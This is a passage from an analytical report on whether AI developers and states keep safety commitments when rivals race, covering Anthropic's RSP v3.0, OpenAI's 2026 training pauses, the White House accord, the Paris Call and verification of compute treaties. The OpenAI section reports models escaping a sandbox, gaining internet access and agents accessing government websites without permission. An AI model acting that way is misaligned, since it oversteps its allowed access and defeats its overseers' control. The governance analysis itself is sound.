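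According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their AI but gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. They joined xAI and Mistral, which were already looking for defense partnerships. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. Its executives cited global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. But defense contracts pay well, and the companies would have wanted them even if no rival had been gaining ground. These reversals therefore don't pass the test, although fear of rivals may have contributed.

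All the promises below are voluntary. A company can usually drop one by publishing a new document, so these cases may be weak evidence about treaties with inspections and penalties. The cases are also few and recent, and most involve American companies.

### Clauses tied to what rivals do

Some companies' safety policies take rivals' behavior into account. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires for dangerous models. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" these requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

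OpenAI can use this clause only after a rival has released something, so using it would not be early exit. A company afraid of falling behind permanently might not want to wait that long. Developers can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and by the time they do, the last safe date for responding may have passed.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. One weakness is that the condition about overall risk gets easier to meet as the rival gets more reckless. If the rival's system already causes most of the danger, OpenAI can weaken its own safeguards considerably without adding much to the total. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, but this requires very little if the rival has almost none. The duty to announce the change may matter more, since other companies would at least know that OpenAI had lowered its standards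 and why.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its February 2025 version, is worded more broadly. It recommends some safeguards for the whole industry, because they do little for society unless every relevant developer adopts them, and warns that Google's own adoption may depend on whether others follow. This leaves room for early exit, because Google could cite the wording as soon as it expected a competitor not to adopt similar measures, even if no rival had released anything dangerous.

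Meta's framework of the same month doesn't mention lowering standards to match a rival, but its definitions have a similar effect. Meta committed to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario if Meta could not reduce the risk enough. A model may not meet that definition if a rival's system can already do the same things. A careless release by another developer could therefore loosen the limit on Meta without any change to Meta's policy.

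### Anthropic's decision of February 2026

Anthropic is the strongest candidate for an example of early exit. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set capability levels and the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

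Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company still recommends the more ambitious measures but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic adds that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

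That admission largely settles the question of timing. Anthropic gave up its promise because it expected a disadvantage, before it had suffered one. Semafor reported that an executive made the same argument to TIME in the present tense, saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The promise had not yet burdened Anthropic much either. In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) said it had been able to introduce the safeguards its policy required so far, known as ASL-3, alone and without undue difficulty, but expected the next levels to be much harder. In the terms of the timing models, it left while the limit was still easy to meet because it thought this would soon change.

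Competitors were only part of the explanation. Anthropic also found that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Slower studies, including a large laboratory trial, gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. This uncertainty made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act too.

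Politics also mattered, because Anthropic had hoped that governments would help by the time its models became more dangerous but found that they had moved slowly and turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards might also be impossible for any company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited RAND's judgement, in a report, that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

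This last problem would have existed even without a rival. If Anthropic had kept its promise and could not meet the standard, it would have had to stop, perhaps for years. The decision therefore seems to be partly an early exit and partly an escape from a standard that the company doubted it could reach.

The old policy was also less rigid than Anthropic later suggested. In version 3.0, Anthropic says it made its earlier commitment regardless of whether other developers would do the same. But a note in the October 2024 version allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the American government to regulate. It could have waited for a rival to trigger this narrow exception, but it rewrote the policy in advance, which is further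 evidence that it was acting on expectations.

### What replaced the promise to pause

Anthropic did not give up conditional promises altogether. An appendix to version 3.0 lists what it will do in three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
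| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed these competitors' overall reduction in risk, and to delay as needed until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

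The list has no promise to delay when a careless competitor is level with Anthropic or ahead of it, which is the problem a holdout poses. The promise in the second row requires strong evidence about all competitors, so one such competitor is enough to cancel it. The first row resembles the model by Roussel and colleagues, in which the frontrunner pauses when it is far ahead and starts racing as its lead shrinks.

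Anthropic also has to judge each situation from outside, and it admits that it will often lack the information to do so. That makes its promises hard for others to rely on. A competitor that improved its safeguards hoping Anthropic would respond could not be sure that Anthropic would notice, or that a third company wouldn't spoil the arrangement. The appendix was still in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), published in July.

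Semafor quoted a board member who contrasted the new policy with "tying [ourselves] to the mast", as Odysseus did so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Odysseus's crew refused to untie him, but Anthropic's board can approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body the company set up to help oversee it. The original promise therefore had the weakness that bargaining theory would predict, since nobody outside the company could enforce it once keeping it hurt the company.

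### The objections of November 2026

The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organization, led the best-known public attack on Anthropic's conduct. The signatories of *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published November 18, 2026, point out that Anthropic warns self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse it of using its reputation for safety to court investors while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges", and conclude that it is not a safe AI company. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the organizers also cited the February decision.

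The word "quietly" is unfair, because Anthropic published its reasons for that decision on the day the new policy took effect. The charge about money is harder to dismiss. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that Anthropic went public the day after the statement appeared and raised more than $81 billion, the most in any initial public offering. Investors might well have worried about a pledge that could one day halt the company's main business. But the offering came nine months after the policy changed, and there is no public evidence that investors asked for the change.

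Some of the critics could also have financial motives. The signatories include Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who now runs another AI company. The signatories also disagree about what should happen instead. Guillaume Verdon, who promotes faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos, signed alongside Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US. Their shared criticism of Anthropic does not show that they would all have wanted it to keep its promise to pause.

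Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, criticizes the company in City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’*, describing people there as "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. This belief can help make itself true, because each developer that drops its limits gives the others more reason to race. Anthropic's argument about what is best for the world may be correct given what its competitors will do, but it leaves out how Anthropic's own decision affects them.

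That effect could be large, because Anthropic's example seems to have influenced other developers before. The company notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one. If other developers were following Anthropic's lead then, they could also follow it in abandoning restraint.

### OpenAI's pauses

By contrast, OpenAI announced a training pause on August 18, 2026, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment in which the company was testing it. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI moved resources from frontier training to safety. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (August 2026) that the two-week pause covered some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks.

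OpenAI went further on September 20, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. It had also disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without permission. The company promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). On September 28, it also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that was more persistent at completing tasks but did not meet the company's standard for avoiding unauthorized behavior.

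The same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It did not make this conditional on rivals doing the same.

Training resumed on October 1, after 11 days. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that frontier training now runs without live internet access, that its strongest models continually test the containment, and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Its stated reason for resuming therefore matched the condition it had set. Outsiders cannot tell whether it would have waited longer if no rival had been close behind.

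*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies, though agreement might be hard to reach. Nine days later, OpenAI paused on its own terms.

The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. In the earlier illustration, a holdout gained eight months on its rival for each year of restraint. At that rate, a 25-day pause would give a rival about 17 days, even if OpenAI had stopped all its work, which it had not. A company could lose that much ground many times before the gap became impossible to close. The pauses show that a leading company will sometimes stop without waiting for its rivals, but not that it would keep to a limit for years while one of them pulled ahead.

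Other motives may have made the pauses easier. OpenAI was short of computing power and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, so it may have had good uses for the chips that training would have occupied. It also kept competing for customers during the pause, launching a range of new products on September 29 while reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The company also had a reputation to repair. Basu cited a New York Times report, published the same day, that executives had dismissed internal concerns well before OpenAI's models started breaking into other organizations' systems.

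The two companies may have acted differently mostly because they faced different kinds of danger. OpenAI paused because its own models had misbehaved, and another escape would have harmed it whatever its rivals did. Anthropic changed its policy because safeguards might one day be very costly, and a rival's models could still cause the harms those safeguards were meant to prevent. The models by Tan and by Katzke and Futerman differ mainly on this point, and these cases suggest that each could be right about a different kind of danger.

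### The White House accord

Governments have so far asked AI companies for few commitments that the companies might regret if a rival that made no such commitments advanced. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term his administration uses for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, listed the accord's four layers of controls. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee it all.

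The accord does not limit how capable a model may be or how fast a company may build it. It creates no legal duties, and Trump called it "morally binding". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

The signatories were still taking part in early December 2026, when Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the six companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the month. This is weak evidence against early exit, because the companies would gain so little by leaving. An auditor costs money and may cause some delay, but hiring one would hardly let a Chinese competitor that is already some months behind overtake the company. The accord also covers the main American competitors,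 so none of them gives up much relative to the others.

### The Paris Call

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security when President Macron hosted it on November 9, 2026, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions, though. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral were among the companies that signed.

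Lists of the other signatories differ. Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but only nine companies, leaving out Sakana AI. The extra countries may have signed later, since the Canadian government said the declaration remained open to new signatories, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026).

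The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training. They also agreed to support independent evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". All the signatories agreed to share information about serious incidents. The declaration sets no common limit on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak.

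OpenAI and Anthropic made these promises even though Google, Meta and the Chinese companies did not. This is evidence against the idea that developers will refuse every commitment their rivals reject. But the commitments are mild, and some may help the companies that make them. For example, a company can protect itself if it learns of another developer's security incident, and it avoids damage to its own business if it can shut down a runaway model.

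Neither Stanciuc nor Anadolu Ajansı reported that any signatory had left or threatened to leave because of the holdouts, but both reports appeared the day after the signing and could hardly have recorded an exit. Even a much longer period without exits would be little evidence about a binding cap on training, because the Call's signatories can still build larger models as fast as they like.

Signing is also a poor guide to how careful a company is. The Future of Life Institute's summer index gave failing safety grades to xAI, Mistral and China's DeepSeek. But Elon Musk had signed the White House accord for xAI, and Mistral had joined the Paris Call. A restrained party that worried only about non-signatories could therefore overlook competitors that signed but took greater risks than it did.

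### Would people accept limits that China refused?

Voters could make it easier or harder for a government to stay in a burdensome agreement. Most broad survey questions about slowing AI can't show which, because people who favor limits may assume the limits would apply to everyone.

A survey that Gallup ran in spring 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, found that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities developed more slowly as a result. Only 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. Gallup did not ask what people would want if China refused to accept similar rules. Some of the 80% might have answered differently if told that slower development would let China take the lead.

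A better survey would randomly assign people to different versions of the question. One group could read that China had accepted the limit, another that China had refused, and a third that China had refused and was expected to overtake the United States within two years. Suppose support were 75%, 60% and 40%. The fall from 75% to 60% would measure the effect of China's refusal, and the fall from 60% to 40% would measure the effect of its expected growth. Only the second comparison would directly test the motive for early exit.

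People who work in AI have expressed roughly this conditional preference. City AM reported that more than 1,000 of them, including Amodei and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, backed an international effort to develop ways of slowing frontier AI. Their request was for a joint slowdown, with no promise to slow down alone. Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow development without help from regulators.

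These positions fit a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it could count on the others to do the same. They also fit a company that wants to keep racing and uses the lack of an agreement as an excuse. Observers could tell the two kinds of company apart only after governments offered a workable agreement, which the first would sign and the second would look for another reason to delay.

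## Proposals to slow or bind the rising side, and what supports them

If fast growth frightens a declining rival into acting, it seems the rising side could easily fix this by growing more slowly. The models by Fearon and Powell exclude this option because they fix the size of the power shift in advance. But states choose how many weapons to build, and AI developers choose how many chips to buy. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) asks why rivals don't bargain over those choices too.

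### Trading away future power

Chadefaux starts with a two-period version of Fearon's problem. Two states divide a territory worth 1 in each period, and the winner of a war takes all of it from then on. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the declining side's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.3 and the discount factor is 0.9. A war reduces each side's total payoff by 0.1. The whole territory is worth 1.9 over the two periods, so the declining side can expect 0.7 × 1.9 − 0.1 = 1.23 by fighting at once. If it waits, it can get at most 1 now and 0.2 later, worth 1.18 in total after discounting, so it fights.

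Chadefaux then lets the two sides trade resources, such as troops or weapons, which matter only because they raise the chance of winning. The rising side can hand over some of its future strength as well as some of its current territory. The table shows how much territory it must give up now, depending on how strong it will become.

| Rising side's chance of winning in the second period | Territory it must give up in the first |
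|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1.05, more than there is |
| 0.64 | Almost all of it |
| 0.50 | 0.87 |
| 0.30 (no growth) | 0.69 |

Every workable combination leaves the rising side with 0.67 in total, compared with 0.47 from a war. It gains nothing from growing past about 0.64, because that would start the war. Chadefaux proves that when states can trade power in this way, they never fight in equilibrium, however large or fast the shift would have been. A power shift between two states therefore can't explain a war unless something also stops them from bargaining over the shift.

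States have sometimes made such bargains. After the First World War, the United States was on course to overtake the British navy and had announced plans for one "second to none". It then called the conference that produced the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones were scrapped. In the 18th century, the French foreign minister Choiseul deliberately kept France's fleet at two thirds the size of Britain's. France and West Germany went further in 1951 by putting their coal and steel industries under a common High Authority. It could fine violators but not physically stop them, so its main value for security was early warning. The arrangement also let the German economy keep growing.

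Chadefaux suspects that there are many more cases, since a state that expects its growth to cause trouble may choose not to grow without announcing it. That is plausible but hard to test, because a state that holds back looks much like one that never wanted more weapons. Restraint has also failed to prevent war. On July 30, 1914, the French prime minister ordered troops to withdraw 10 kilometers from the German border, and France and Germany were at war within days.

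### Why AI is hard to trade away

Chadefaux's result requires capabilities that a state can give up in any amount, and AI only partly fits. A holdout can switch off chips, but its researchers can't forget what they have learned. Chadefaux replies that knowledge adds to power mostly in combination with material resources, and sketches a formula that multiplies the two. In one version, power depends on the square root of the product of computing power and algorithm quality. If the algorithms became four times as good, the holdout could cancel the gain by using a quarter as much computing power. An agreement on chips could still hold power steady, but the limit would have to tighten as research advanced. Finke likewise expects AI to keep improving under a fixed cap on training compute, because of better algorithms and data.

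Some capabilities also come in jumps. Chadefaux gives the example of a first nuclear weapon. A country either has one or doesn't, so it may have no way to make a concession of the right size. If it gives up too little, its rival still attacks, and if it gives up too much, it becomes the side that fears its rival's future power. An AI system that can do AI research without human help might be a similar threshold.

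AI also supplies both benefits and power. A holdout could scrap a battleship without making its citizens poorer, but slowing its AI might mean giving up new medicines and economic growth. Fearon's later model, in which gradual concessions that strengthen a rival don't lead to war, assumes that both states value the future equally. Chadefaux shows that war becomes possible when they don't. The most dangerous pairing is a patient declining state and an impatient rising one. The declining state wants large concessions now to make up for being weaker later, and the rising state cares too much about the present to make them. A holdout whose AI companies need revenue this year might be impatient, though Chadefaux warns that nobody can directly observe how much a state values the future.

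A third rival gives a state more to lose from restraint. In Chadefaux's three-player model, a state that weakens itself to reassure one neighbor gets a worse deal from another, and may prefer war with the first. A holdout that slowed down to reassure the signatories would likewise lose ground to anyone else still racing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty by the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), roughly estimates how soon others would catch up. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next closest actor would probably do so in a couple of years.

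Finally, leaders who agree to limit their country's power may be punished for it at home. Japan's prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, accepted further naval limits in 1930, which many in the army and on the right regarded as treason, and a gunman shot him later that year. A successor may also abandon the bargain, so the declining side has to judge whether a series of future governments will keep it.

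### Growth that a rival can't see

Chadefaux assumes that each side knows exactly what the other is doing. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, study what happens if a state can build up its strength in secret. In their model, a state decides whether to invest in weapons, which take time to build. Its rival sees only an unreliable sign of this decision and can attack before the weapons are ready.

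If a rival could see each of a state's investments in time to respond, there would be no war. The rival would attack if an investment threatened it enough, and the state, knowing this, would not make it. So a preventive war over growth that a state has chosen requires the rival to be uncertain whether the state is growing.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a state loses 6 by arming and gains 10 if its rival doesn't interfere. The rival would lose 50 if the state succeeded, but it can prevent this by attacking, which loses it 10. It can't tell whether the state is arming. If the state never armed, the rival would never attack, but then arming would be worthwhile. In equilibrium, the state arms 20% of the time, so the rival expects to lose 10 whether or not it attacks (0.2 × 50 = 10). The rival attacks 40% of the time, so the state's expected gain from arming equals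 what it loses by arming (0.6 × 10 = 6). Four in five attacks then hit a state that isn't arming. If the rival lost only 5 by attacking, nine in ten would. In Debs and Monteiro's model, too, more effective preventive wars are more likely to strike innocent targets.

Even imperfect monitoring can prevent this. Suppose that the arming state would lose 10 if attacked, and that its rival attacks only if it finds proof of arming. With a 20% chance of discovery, the state expects to gain 0.8 × 10 = 8 by arming, spends 6 on the weapons and expects to lose 0.2 × 10 = 2 from an attack, so it breaks even. At any higher chance of discovery, it does better by not arming. But monitoring works only if the discovery comes before the weapons are ready.

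Debs and Monteiro apply their theory to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. A nuclear-armed Iraq would have greatly changed the balance of power in the Gulf, and American leaders expected an easy victory. They also could not be sure what Iraq was doing, since United Nations inspectors had left in 1998. Under these conditions, the theory predicts an attack on ambiguous evidence, possibly against a country that isn't arming. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had not restarted it.

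The timing of the invasion is harder to explain this way. Inspectors had returned in November 2002, and in early March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program. The United States could have waited to learn more, but invaded later that month. Its leaders may have distrusted the inspections or wanted to remove Saddam Hussein whatever the inspectors found. The war also cost far more than they had expected, so misjudgment explains part of the decision.

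Mistakes could be even more common when signatories respond by leaving an agreement, since they usually lose less by leaving than by attacking. The threat to leave also deters less than the threat to attack, because it matters only to a holdout that benefits from the signatories' restraint.

### Can signatories see AI growth in time?

In the chapter for the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage is fairly optimistic about tracking computing power, because a handful of companies dominate the production of advanced chips, including Nvidia in the United States, TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands. Large data centers also need a lot of construction and electricity, which outsiders can observe. It is harder to find out what the chips are doing. It is also harder to find out who controls a data center, since one country may run its systems on chips in another.

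A chip can carry out only so many calculations per second, so inspectors could compare the total capacity of a country's chips with the uses the country can document. Brundage calls the undocumented capacity "dark compute" and suggests reducing it to an acceptable level.

How much computing inspectors can safely miss depends on how much a dangerous system needs. The MIRI draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Suppose a country has a million chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 achieves in training. If inspectors could account for 95% of the country's computing, the remaining 5%, equivalent to 50,000 chips, could reach the banned level in about 14 hours. A run a thousand times larger would take about 19 months, giving inspectors much more time to find it.

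The draft would therefore also prohibit anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach the banned level, but only 18 days to reach the level that requires approval.

Signatories would get the most warning if a holdout had to build new data centers. According to Finke, the fastest planned construction of a one-gigawatt frontier data center takes 12 months. Signatories would get much less warning if the holdout switched existing data centers from serving customers to training, a change that satellite images might not show.

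### Would inspectors learn too much?

In the same collection, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" where ordinary arms control can't work, even if governments are willing, because inspectors can't tell civilian from military AI without learning a country's secrets. IAEA inspectors could visit nuclear power plants without learning much about a country's conventional forces, so governments could tolerate them. To find out what an AI model was for, inspectors might need to see its algorithms, training data and the plans for using it.

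The strength of this argument depends on what the agreement limits. A ban on military AI would require inspectors to tell military uses from civilian ones, but a cap on computing power would apply to both, so inspectors might only have to count operations. Brundage hopes special hardware could confirm that a system stays within agreed limits without revealing how it works. Inspectors could combine this with software checks.

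Patell and Guest cite an estimate that flexible hardware for enforcing such limits might take "several years" to develop. They also point out that a rival would need confidence both that the AI systems it knows about obey the rules and that there are no dangerous systems it doesn't know about. Hardware inside a declared data center can help only with the first. Until better hardware exists, the MIRI draft would give inspectors ongoing physical access to chips, the kind of access that Vaynman and Volpe expect governments to refuse. The draft would also restrict some AI research and use interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance, which would bring inspectors even closer to a country's secrets.

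Vaynman and Volpe also disagree with Brundage about chips. They think AI lacks the choke points that would let one country control it, and they cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, which built competitive models despite American export controls. DeepSeek's success shows that restricting chips doesn't reliably keep a rival from making good models, but inspectors might still be able to count the chips.

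Their own proposal is an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Its members could run military systems on separate hardware or add technical markers to them. Rocketry offers some precedent. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. They later put the missiles in underground silos and launched the space rockets from above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart.

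A cartel could help rivals monitor drones or missiles that use AI, but it would do less for signatories who feared a holdout's AI research itself, because a civilian system that sped up AI development could cause the power shift before anyone had built it into a weapon. Vaynman and Volpe assume that the major powers will reach important milestones at about the same time, which would give signatories less reason to fear a holdout.

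### Promises with penalties attached

If signatories can't stop a holdout's growth, they may still want assurance about how it will use its power. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They consider four kinds of costly signal, which differ in when the cost arises and whether the cost depends on keeping the promise.

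| Signal | When the state pays | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that would damage its reputation if broken |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Spending money on research into how to make AI respect other countries' sovereignty |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continuing to pay for that research every year |
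| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | Placing assets with a third party |

Sunk and installment costs work poorly because an aggressive government would be willing to pay them too. Suppose a preventive attack would cost any government 40, and an aggressive one could gain another 100 by exploiting its lead later. A restrained government would pay up to 40 to convince its rivals not to attack, but an aggressive one would pay up to 140, so the rivals would learn nothing from seeing the government pay.

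A penalty for breaking the promise is more useful. A penalty above 100 would deter even the aggressive government, and the restrained one would not incur it. But the penalty may not stay large enough. If AI raised the gain from exploiting the lead to 1,000, a penalty of 100 would hardly matter. Patell and Guest call this the *power shift problem*, and they call the risk that a government's intentions will change the *type shift problem*. Unlike a signal that only revealed good intentions, a penalty that stayed large enough would also deter a government whose intentions had changed.

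Patell and Guest suggest that the United States put assets in escrow with a third party, which would return them only if the United States kept its promise. If the return date were fixed, the United States could wait until then and attack, so Patell and Guest propose keeping American AI chips in another country indefinitely. American developers could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. A powerful United States might try to take the chips back by force, but it would have to attack both the host and its original target at about the same time. The host would also have to be trustworthy, since it could seize the chips without good cause.

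Other measures would use American institutions. Congress could demand a say before any first strike and close loopholes that let presidents delay reporting covert action. Developers could write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Patell and Guest think that several such measures combined might reassure a rival, even though each is weak alone. They also warn that announcing special rules for AI-derived weapons could suggest they were coming.

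### Removing the option to attack

*Foreclosure guarantees* would make an attack very difficult or impossible, not just expensive. For example, a country might build AI systems that can't design new weapons or that reliably refuse to do so. Patell and Guest also discuss "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to an attack.

These guarantees would be the strongest form of reassurance, but nobody yet knows how to provide them. Users often get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent. An AI that refused to help with weapons might still make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons without its help. It might also help build a successor that didn't refuse. To prevent that, each system would have to ensure that its successor had the same guarantee, whatever its developers later wanted. Patell and Guest point out that this would make it harder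 to change an AI's goals, which is an important safeguard against accidents, and that someone could use the same technique to lock in bad principles.

They are more hopeful about rivals that are unsure what will happen. Suppose a rival sees a 50% chance that AI could give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would get it if so, and a 50% chance that the United States would then use it against the rival. The overall danger is 12.5%. If American signals of restraint lowered the last figure to 20%, the danger would fall to 5%. That would be enough to reassure a rival that would go to war only if the danger exceeded 10%.

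A holdout's promise of restraint might not be enough to keep a signatory in an agreement, because a signatory might leave over a 1% danger. Patell and Guest also define restraint narrowly, as not threatening another country's survival. A holdout could keep that promise and still dictate the terms of trade, so it would need to promise much more to reassure signatories who feared a bad peace.

### Making it cheaper to wait

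Signatories can wait longer if they share in the holdout's gains. Brundage suggests rewarding countries that follow common safety standards with early access to commercial AI products and some technical insights. A holdout could make signatories a similar offer, which would ease the problem Powell identified, that a rising side can transfer only a limited amount today.

A holdout could easily give the signatories access to its AI system over the internet, but it could also easily cut them off, so they would be relying on the same promise of good behavior they already doubt. It couldn't take back a copy of the model, but handing one over would strengthen the signatories and might defeat the purpose of an agreement meant to keep dangerous AI from spreading. In another chapter of the collection, Mueller writes that sharing technology can reduce a rival's suspicion while making the rival better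 able to attack. Mueller thinks rewards tend to work best when they are continuous and depend on good behavior.

Signatories could also wait longer if they kept chips, power supplies and research teams ready to resume AI development, because they could then respond faster. The MIRI draft would preserve some of this readiness as a side effect. It would let people keep using existing AI in monitored data centers, and a party that left could switch the same chips to training.

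But readiness also makes leaving easier and more rewarding, so partners may distrust it. Finke has a similar concern about agreements with a fixed end date, because developers who expected the limits to lapse could spend the final months preparing to race. Signatories could reduce the danger by storing reserve chips under joint control and agreeing to release them only if inspectors confirmed that a holdout had passed a certain point. Each signatory would then have some protection against the holdout but be less able to surprise its partners.

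Penalties, by contrast, make leaving worse for the country that leaves. Brundage proposes that countries get advanced chips only if they accept safety standards and audits. If a country broke the rules or withdrew from the audits, suppliers could stop selling to it or switch off its chips remotely. Tariffs, financial restrictions and, in extreme cases, military threats could follow. Brundage wants the triggers for each response to be clear in advance so that the threats are believable.

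Losing access to chips would also slow a party's recovery after it left. In the earlier timing example, adding a year to the response lag would move the last safe exit from two years to one. A moderate penalty could therefore encourage a frightened signatory to leave sooner, especially if its dependence on foreign chips was growing. A severe penalty might leave it with no safe exit, which would keep it in the agreement or deter it from joining. The threat would have little effect on a country that made its own chips, and Brundage expects China to produce more of its own over time.

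Resilience makes waiting less dangerous without changing the penalties for leaving an agreement. Frelinger and Mueller recommend that the United States prepare to withstand a rival's advances, whoever reaches AGI first. Under their "AGI Rideout" strategy, the country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter new military uses of AI. Mazarr also prefers resilience, mutual restraint and assurance to threats of preventive war.

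Resilience reduces a signatory's loss from falling behind, as nuclear deterrence may do for a few great powers. By the earlier rule, if that loss fell from 100 times the benefit of staying longer to 20 times, the signatory could wait until the chance of a fast-growing holdout reached about 5%, instead of 1%. Most resilience measures also threaten no one. But Mueller notes that they can be expensive and that private companies may resist giving up efficiency for protection. Frelinger and Mueller designed the strategy for a country that keeps developing AI without limits. A signatory that accepts limits might find it harder to counter a holdout's most advanced systems if it could not build similar ones to study.

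### A treaty that tries not to have holdouts

The MIRI draft is more forceful and would leave no capable country outside. The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its first Executive Council. They would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure in return for joining. Countries that refused could face sanctions, visa bans and export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. As a last resort, the coalition would disrupt their efforts to develop superintelligence.

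This could work against a country that imported its chips and had few ways to retaliate. The holdout in the opening case, which has its own chips and engineers, would be harder to stop, especially if it had nuclear weapons. Mazarr's doubts about threats of sabotage would then apply to the treaty as well. The draft also relies on the chip industry being concentrated enough to monitor, and it warns that the longer governments delay, the more chips may spread and supply bottlenecks may ease.

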